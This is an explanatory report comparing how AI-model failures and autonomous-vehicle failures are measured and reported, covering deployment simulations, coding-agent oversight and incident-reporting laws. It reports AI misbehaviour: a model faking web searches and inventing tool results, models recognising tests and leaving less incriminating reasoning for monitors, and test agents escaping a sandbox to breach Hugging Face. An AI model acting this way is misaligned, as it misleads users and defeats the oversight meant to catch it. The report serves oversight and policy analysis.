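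| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

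OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across all the models studied. The rate of invented tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The forecast for emotional reliance is more worrying, because replies that encouraged an unhealthy dependence on the model became 2.5 times as common when the simulation had predicted a slight decrease.

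The worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT over the period. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found the problem, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure, which the team already knew existed.

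To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users, where a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. Most of the largest errors remained, which points to the simulation's setup rather than a change in what people were asking. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the cause was a difference between how the simulation and ChatGPT ran the model, and says it has since fixed this. But each of these models was a modest step from the last, and users of a model with major new abilities may ask for things that no old conversation contains.

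### Failures too rare for the sample

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. By the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample of that size shows only that failures occur in fewer than about one in 67,000 replies. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000. At that rate, the sample would contain one case on average, but 37% of the time it would contain none.

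The check after release used about 700,000 conversations, which lowers the limit on the failure rate to one in 233,000. If people used the model a billion times a day, it could still fail almost 4,300 times daily. The limit is weaker for failures that nobody has thought of, because someone must notice them. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would recognise a new kind of failure in their audit once it had appeared ten times, so they could rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000.

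A developer can find more failures in a sample of the same size by drawing more of it from risky conversations, then correcting for the oversampling. If 1% of conversations contained nearly all the failures, a sample drawn only from those would contain about 100 times as many failures as a random sample of the same size, and the developer would divide the measured rate by 100 to estimate the overall rate. This depends on knowing which conversations are risky. OpenAI continues to use red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

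### Models that recognise a test

Real conversations have another advantage, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of standard tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made the standard tests recognisable. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of attempts at alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

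Agents are harder to simulate, since one reply can involve hundreds of commands, file edits and network requests. If OpenAI let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate each tool's response. To make the responses realistic, OpenAI gives the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

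The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% with it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the two may share blind spots, as may Waymo's Simulator and Critic.

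OpenAI has since used the method on a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. The graders for misalignment in the earlier study relied on that reasoning. If the new graders do too, some of the drop may be due to Astra leaving less evidence there. According to the news site Transformer, Astra also mentions much more often than Sol did that it is being evaluated. The reassuring 5.1% figure is for GPT-5.2 and may not hold for Astra.

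### Looking for trouble in users' reactions

A grader finds the kinds of failure that somebody has described to it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find others. A reasoning model searches past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then assesses whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change. It groups the problems it finds so that researchers can see patterns.

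A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request didn't make clear whether to delete some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user then reported that all their data was gone. A grader that saw only ChatGPT's reply might have passed it. The method also flagged a conversation in which ChatGPT helped a user make someone they were interested in cry. It flagged this conversation only because the user was growing anxious about getting a reply, although the person at risk was someone else.

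Conversations in which the mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. They are a good place to look, but most violations are elsewhere. If the mood worsened in one conversation in ten, those conversations would make up about 18% of all conversations with violations. The method is also weak at detecting flattery like GPT-4o's, which users enjoyed. Sheahan uses mood only to guide the search, not to train models, so it can still serve as a signal.

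### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI has access to OpenAI's own conversation data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team had recent models write a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations.

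Forecasts from WildChat were better than one might expect from such old data. For the three models in the main study, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one.

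Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, though hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average.

An outside group could use WildChat to compare chatbots from different companies, as Sheahan and Carroll did for 15 models from four developers, though their judge, an OpenAI model, might rate other OpenAI models too highly. But outsiders cannot check the failure rates they get from WildChat. The evidence that such rates are roughly right comes from OpenAI's private records and covers only OpenAI's models.

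### Interruptions of coding agents

The closest equivalent to a disengagement is a person stopping an agent mid-task. Anthropic reports that human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. A robotaxi company would probably announce a similar drop in safety-driver takeovers as progress.

Part of the fall in interruptions may well reflect skill, because Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months. It could also reflect trust, if people let the agent run for longer before stepping in. Among all users, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when better models came out, which suggests that people's behavior was changing as well as the software. The agent can also pre-empt an interruption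 by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so an analyst should count its questions alongside the interruptions, much as one would count a robotaxi's requests for remote assistance.

Inattention would also lower the rate, and there is now good evidence that users are inattentive. Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action by default, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

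If an agent proposed 100 dangerous commands a week, attentive users would stop 17 and tired users would stop 5. As users tired, the number of logged stops would fall by 71% even though the agent had not changed. A developer could correct for this by regularly planting harmless fake commands, as the experiment did. If users caught 5% of the fakes and 5 real commands, the developer could estimate that the agent had proposed about 100 dangerous commands.

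The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own work was at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of approval requests, since it was replacing them with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of approving requests but points out that the check still missed 11%.

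The check became the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. Interruption rates from before and after that change reflect different kinds of supervision, even for the same model. The commands the check blocks could also become a useful record, like the paths that Waymo's onboard layer rejects.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (AI 800-4), surveyed these difficulties, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Practitioners complained that they had no agreed measures or thresholds, few verified answers to check a model against, logs scattered over many systems and little incentive to share incidents. The report collects opinions and does not measure how often monitoring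 fails. Robotaxi companies would recognize some of these problems, but others have no close parallel in driving.

Whether a model's reply counts as harmful depends on the grader's instructions, while people rarely disagree about whether a car hit something. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, one low score for hateful content came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. A total of all failures would also be hard to interpret, because a needless question would count as much as a reply that feeds a delusion.

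Much of the harm from language models happens after the log ends. A car records the jolt of a collision, but OpenAI learned about the Excel macro only because the user returned to complain. Claude sometimes orders financial trades through Anthropic's API, and Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone carries them out. Some harms are also too diffuse to see in any single conversation. If a model made millions of people slightly worse at judging evidence, there might be no incident to report. Rao and colleagues found no settled way to record this kind of harm. Police reports and insurance claims cover much of what car logs miss, but there are no equally complete records for language models.

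A failure rate that looks small in a log of ordinary use can still be dangerous when people misuse a model deliberately. Passengers do not usually try to make a robotaxi crash, but some users work hard to get a model to help them do damage. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series. Past conversations are also of little use for assessing new abilities. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, and users of a weaker model could not have obtained that help however they asked.

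Privacy limits what even the developer sees. Anyone can film a robotaxi in the street, but people tell chatbots things they would not want a safety researcher to read. OpenAI's models may fail in different ways in the conversations it leaves out, such as those of business customers and people who opt out. Anthropic studies its records through software that groups similar activities and drops any group with too few customers. This protects individuals but would also hide a dangerous use that only two or three people had discovered.

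Unlike a fleet, some models have no central operator. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run or alter a copy without sending records back. One participant in the workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Waymo could update every car in its school-bus recall, but a developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope people switch.

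A model can also do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Records of public use could not have warned of this. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. Astra had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Software now monitors everything Astra does with tools inside the company and alerts people who can stop it. This internal use counts as exposure, just as a test car's miles do. But a test car drives on public roads, while outsiders learn about a model's internal use only if its developer tells them.

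## Whether vehicle reporting rules can be carried over to frontier models

From 2014 until April 2026, California made every company that tested self-driving cars on its roads report how often a person had to take over. The state dropped the requirement after concluding that the reports revealed little about safety. Lawmakers are now deciding what frontier model developers must report, and California's experience shows that a count can mislead even when every company files it on time.

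### Why California stopped counting takeovers

Each company with a testing permit sent California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly list of disengagements and the number of miles its cars had driven autonomously. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", even though a list of each company's disengagements per mile looks like a safety ranking.

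Suppose two companies test identical software, one mostly on freeways and the other downtown, where difficult moments come up five times as often per mile. The downtown company's test drivers are also twice as likely to take over in those moments, and it counts takeovers that merely free a stuck car, which doubles its total again. It will report 20 times as many disengagements per mile.

Even the California DMV has described its old reporting rule in two ways. The regulation covered failures that the technology detected and takeovers needed for safety. But when the DMV explained why it was ending the reports, it said they covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the narrower reading would have looked safer than a company that followed the broader reading.

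Companies that wanted a low figure also had a reason to tell their test drivers to wait longer before taking over. If a driver waits another half-second, the software may handle the situation, leaving no disengagement to report, but it may also fail and leave the driver less time to intervene. The DMV does not cite a company that gave such an instruction. It did object that the count reflected "conservative safety practices" as well as real faults, so a company could have improved its figure by being less careful.

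The reports also left out commercial service, where most of the driving now happens. In the year to November 2025, all permit holders together drove just over 9 million test miles. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, puts Waymo's mileage in the state at 61.5 million between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 22 million a year.

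### What the new rules count

The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies now report system failures, immobilisations and hard braking, together with the miles they drive. They had 120 days to prepare, so the first data should date from late August.

A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. When a test driver takes over because of one, the company reports the time, the place and the cause. It no longer reports takeovers that happen for other reasons.

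An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company reports how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of its cars stopped at the same time. Reports of simultaneous stops should reveal shared failures, such as the one in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped in the road.

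Hard braking must be reported only if it happens during testing, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The car must also slow by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The DMV chose these thresholds to exclude harmless braking, because reporting it might mislead the public. They also exclude hard braking on slower city streets, where there are many pedestrians.

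The DMV says these measures are more closely connected to safety than disengagements are. That seems right, but the industry had asked for the change, and the new system gives companies more say over what counts. In the takeover at the left turn in Munich, nothing had malfunctioned, because the planning software had never been able to allow for a hidden car. A company could reasonably decide that this was not a system failure. The van was not immobilised either, and if the driver did the braking, it would not count as a braking event. One of the most informative takeovers in the Munich log could therefore be missing from all three reports. Another company might include it as a case of degraded performance, so differing definitions remain a problem.

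A car that drives past a stopped school bus would probably be missing too, since it doesn't have to fail, stop or brake hard to do so. The new rules rely on the police to catch such violations. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. These notices don't depend on the company's software detecting its own mistake, but an officer has to be there.

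### Limits short of a ban

Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it took action against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the limits the agency can now impose, including those on fleet size, location, speed and weather. In November 2026, after the closed-lane incidents, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

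A company that wants a limit lifted submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. This suits a fleet that learns from its failures, because the limit reduces exposure while the company gathers evidence that the repair works. The quality of the check depends on what the DMV accepts as evidence. Because the company chooses the data, a careful reviewer would ask for cases the company had kept out of training.

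Ordinary software updates face much lighter requirements. The DMV had proposed that companies send it a revised safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe, within ten business days of any material change. It withdrew the proposal after companies objected to the burden and asked what "material" meant. Seven kinds of change, such as a new level of automation or new days of operation, still require a permit modification. An update like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses presumably would not, so the DMV might learn of it only after something went wrong.

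### The federal crash order

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, has collected crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles since 2021. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of its reporting order, took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company must report a serious crash within five days of learning about it if its system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash is serious if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployed. For vehicles designed to drive themselves, a crash is also serious if one of the vehicles had to be towed. Companies must also report lesser crashes involving self-driving systems by the middle of the following month, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

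The 30-second window matters because software can hand over control, or shut down, just before a crash. In October 2021, tiny rounding errors caused the software in a Pony.ai test car to turn off, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a sign. A rule limited to crashes with the software on at impact would not have covered this one.

NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies may ask it to withhold the version of the automated system, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders checking a repair would need those items most. Without the version, they cannot tell whether a crash happened before or after an update.

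The order also doesn't require companies to state how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive, so the counts can't be turned into rates. By June 2026, the total since 2021 was 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. The Assembly's briefing takes the totals to reflect where the cars operate, and they don't show that California's roads or robotaxis are the most dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that a company whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes than a rival because it learns of more.

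Some dangerous behaviour involves no crash. Popa (2026) reports in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that driverless vehicles were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and that in July 2026 NHTSA demanded that companies present solutions by the end of the month. The agency can act on such events because its power to investigate defects does not depend on the crash order. Its inquiry into the behaviour of Waymo's cars around school buses, which led to the recall query, also began without a crash.

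### What frontier developers must report

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
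- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

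The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes.

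The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office reviews them and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From January 2027, it must also publish an anonymised summary each year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. But the incident provisions do not let the office demand a fuller account or order a developer to restrict a model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the consequences of these reports unclear.

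New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition of an incident, as does Illinois's SB 315, but gives developers 72 hours to report one. Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own annual report. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

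Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to carry such risk. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish these reports. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and have the model restricted, withdrawn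 or recalled.

The table compares these regimes with the vehicle rules.

| | California vehicle rules | Federal vehicle rules | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Crashes, system failures, immobilisations, hard braking | Crashes with the system on in the previous 30 seconds | Severe harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | Serious harm; the code adds cybersecurity breaches |
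| Exposure data | Miles driven | None required | None required | None required with a report |
| Independent detection | Police notices | Police, news media, complaints | Public reports and whistleblowers | Alerts from a scientific panel |
| Investigation | DMV can request records | NHTSA can open a defect investigation | Office reviews what it receives | Commission can demand documents and test the model |
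| Power to restrict use | Limits on fleet size, place, speed and hours; suspension | Recall | None in the incident provisions | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Check on the repair | Company submits data to have a limit lifted | Recall query | None | Final report; no set test |

American laws on frontier models require reports, as vehicle rules do, but include little of what makes vehicle reports useful. A crash report is useful because NHTSA can compel answers about it and later check the repair. The EU has comparable powers over frontier models, but the reports it requires would not let anyone calculate a failure rate.

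### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own agents, which were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model during a test of hacking ability. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) summarizes what was public when it was written. OpenAI had turned off the software that blocks risky hacking requests in its products and had put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online and then broke into Hugging Face.

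Arnold and Llerena conclude that California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of a kind that did not occur, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The fourth, deception, has three conditions.

The agents had to deceive OpenAI. They got around its restrictions, but they may just have used every means available to complete the task, and it was not public whether they had tried to hide their actions. The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it. It probably did, because the test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment and nobody had planned an attack on a real company. Finally, the incident had to show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with limited effects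 falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

All three conditions must hold. If a lawyer gave each a 60% chance and treated them as independent, the chance of meeting all three would be about 22%. Determining whether they hold would also require the kind of information a report is supposed to provide. A regulator cannot know whether an agent was deceptive until somebody has examined its logs, but these laws require the developer to answer that question before it knows whether it must report.

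The EU's code fits the facts better because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's test was supposed to stay in a sandbox but ended up in another company's computers, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the Act covers it.

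OpenAI came forward without waiting for a court to decide. NHTSA has likewise seen most vehicle companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and a developer whose agents had left no visible damage would have had less reason to come forward. Arnold and Llerena also point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most face more scrutiny than those that disclose little.

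Even a compulsory report would have given the state very little information. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that matter, such as how secure the sandbox was, how long the agents were loose before anyone noticed, whether similar incidents had happened before, and what safeguards OpenAI would add before it resumed testing. The short statement that SB 53 requires would not have to cover any of them.

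### When the danger comes before release

SB 53 describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, and several of its other duties begin at release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but letting someone use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. So a model in testing may have no public report, even if it is more capable than any model on sale and runs with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI's did.

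The law does cover some internal use. Its definition of an incident is not limited to released models, and large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a law with no minimum standard for assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer of them or do them less rigorously.

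Vehicle law handles prototypes more simply, because NHTSA's order covers them as soon as they are on a public road, even if they are not for sale. A sandbox is like a private test track. If a prototype broke through the fence and dented a parked car, its developer would have to report the crash by the middle of the next month, with no test for deception or increased catastrophic risk. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever a model under development gets into someone else's systems without permission, which would clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

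The thresholds also differ by a factor of about a million. A self-driving car's crash becomes reportable at about $1,000 of damage, while SB 53's catastrophic category starts at $1 billion. However, SB 53 covers a single injury if it results from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights.

A broader rule would still depend on somebody noticing the incident. Hugging Face noticed this attack because it was the victim and had its own security staff. A smaller organisation might not have detected it, or might never have learned where it came from. Vehicle regulators can learn of incidents from police officers, cameras on buses and complaints from neighbours, but a regulator of frontier models would have to rely much more on the developer's own logs.

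### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the companies' view of what a good system looks like. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper separates three activities that people often confuse.

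Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, usually voluntary and meant to prevent future trouble. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, generally required by law. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. After the break-in, for instance, stopping the agents and helping Hugging Face secure its systems would be incident response. Notifying the state would be reporting, and warning other developers about the weakness in the sandbox would be information sharing.

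The distinction is useful because doing one of these things does not accomplish the others. An office that receives a report may have nobody who can act on it. A deadline that suits a brief notice may be much too short for a report on the cause, and engineers still containing an attack should not have to write that report. The EU's code deals with this by asking for a short first report and a fuller one later, and Arnold and Llerena suggest much the same.

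The Forum worries mainly about over-reporting. If the law defines incidents too broadly, officials may miss the serious ones among thousands of trivial ones, and if the definition is vague, each company will interpret it differently. The Forum would therefore leave near misses and other early warnings mostly to voluntary sharing. It also fears that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report.

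California's disengagement reports are good evidence for the worry about definitions. The state collected reports of takeovers for over a decade but learned little from them, because they mixed real dangers with routine events. The DMV kept near-miss reporting mandatory but replaced the vague event with narrower ones, including hard braking even when no one is harmed. Aviation combines compulsory accident reports with voluntary reports that NASA collects.

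NHTSA's experience also suggests that a regulator can start with a broad rule and trim it. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency extended a reporting deadline from one day to five because its follow-up often took several days to begin. It also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, since the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. The agency now expects reporting to take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. That is roughly ten full-time jobs across the industry, which seems a small burden for what NHTSA calls a primary source of information about possible defects. Starting with a narrow rule would have made it harder for the agency to discover what it was missing.

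Vehicle reporting rules are harder to apply to language models because of the scale at which models are used. Self-driving companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, or about 18 a week, which a small team can read. If people use a model a billion times a day and one use in a million goes wrong, there will be 1,000 failures a day. No regulator could read all of those reports, and most would not be worth reading. Common failures are better reported as periodic totals, with individual reports for events that are severe or that reveal something unexpected about what a model can do.

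### Secrecy and denominators

Developers also have good reason to keep some details private. A full account of how an agent escaped from its sandbox could help somebody else's agent do the same, and attackers can learn where to look from a report that a model can find a certain kind of flaw. SB 53 protects such details by keeping every incident report out of public records, which also keeps harmless information from the public.

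The most useful figure that developers could safely publish would be exposure, meaning the number of tasks their agents completed in a year, which would not help an attacker. SB 53 requires a count of incidents without a denominator, which repeats the weakness of NHTSA's crash data. If California's annual summary listed four incidents one year and eight the next, readers would probably conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous. But if the agents had completed five times as many tasks in the second year, the incident rate would have fallen by 60%. The public needs both the incident count and the number of tasks, because eight incidents do twice as much damage as four of equal severity, whatever the rate.

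A developer might object that usage figures are commercial secrets, as Waymo does about its cars' requests for help. Regulators could address this by publishing broad ranges or an industry total. The choice of unit is a more serious obstacle. Practitioners told the US government's standards institute that they had no agreed measures for monitoring AI, and a single agent task may take anywhere from ten seconds to two days. Miles are also an imperfect unit, as school buses showed, but all companies define them the same way.

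The denominator would have to include internal use. A developer that reported only its customers' tasks would leave out the testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It could also make its record look better by running its riskiest work on unreleased models.

### Training on reported incidents

None of these reporting duties appears to limit what a company may do with its own incident records. A robotaxi company can report a crash to NHTSA and train on the log the same day. That is usually desirable, because the next version of the software should avoid the crash. The same freedom is more worrying with frontier models, because the log of an agent that found an unknown flaw and broke into another company is both evidence of a danger and a worked example of skilled hacking. A developer could use it to teach a model to stay inside its sandbox or to find such flaws faster.

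The Frontier Model Forum's members have accepted a limit of this kind among themselves. Under an agreement they signed in March 2025, a company may use what another member shares only for listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. The list includes some training, because companies may generate artificial examples to fix known safety gaps. But the agreement is voluntary, and because it covers information that a company receives from others, it would not stop OpenAI from training on the logs of its own agents.

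A law could extend that limit to a developer's own records, but it would be hard to enforce. Training that helps a model recognise an attack may also help it carry one out, and an outsider with only the finished model could not tell which records it was trained on. A more modest rule would require the developer to state in its final report whether it had trained on the incident, and for what purpose. If it had, the regulator would know that the incident could no longer serve as an independent test of the repair, and could ask for a different test.
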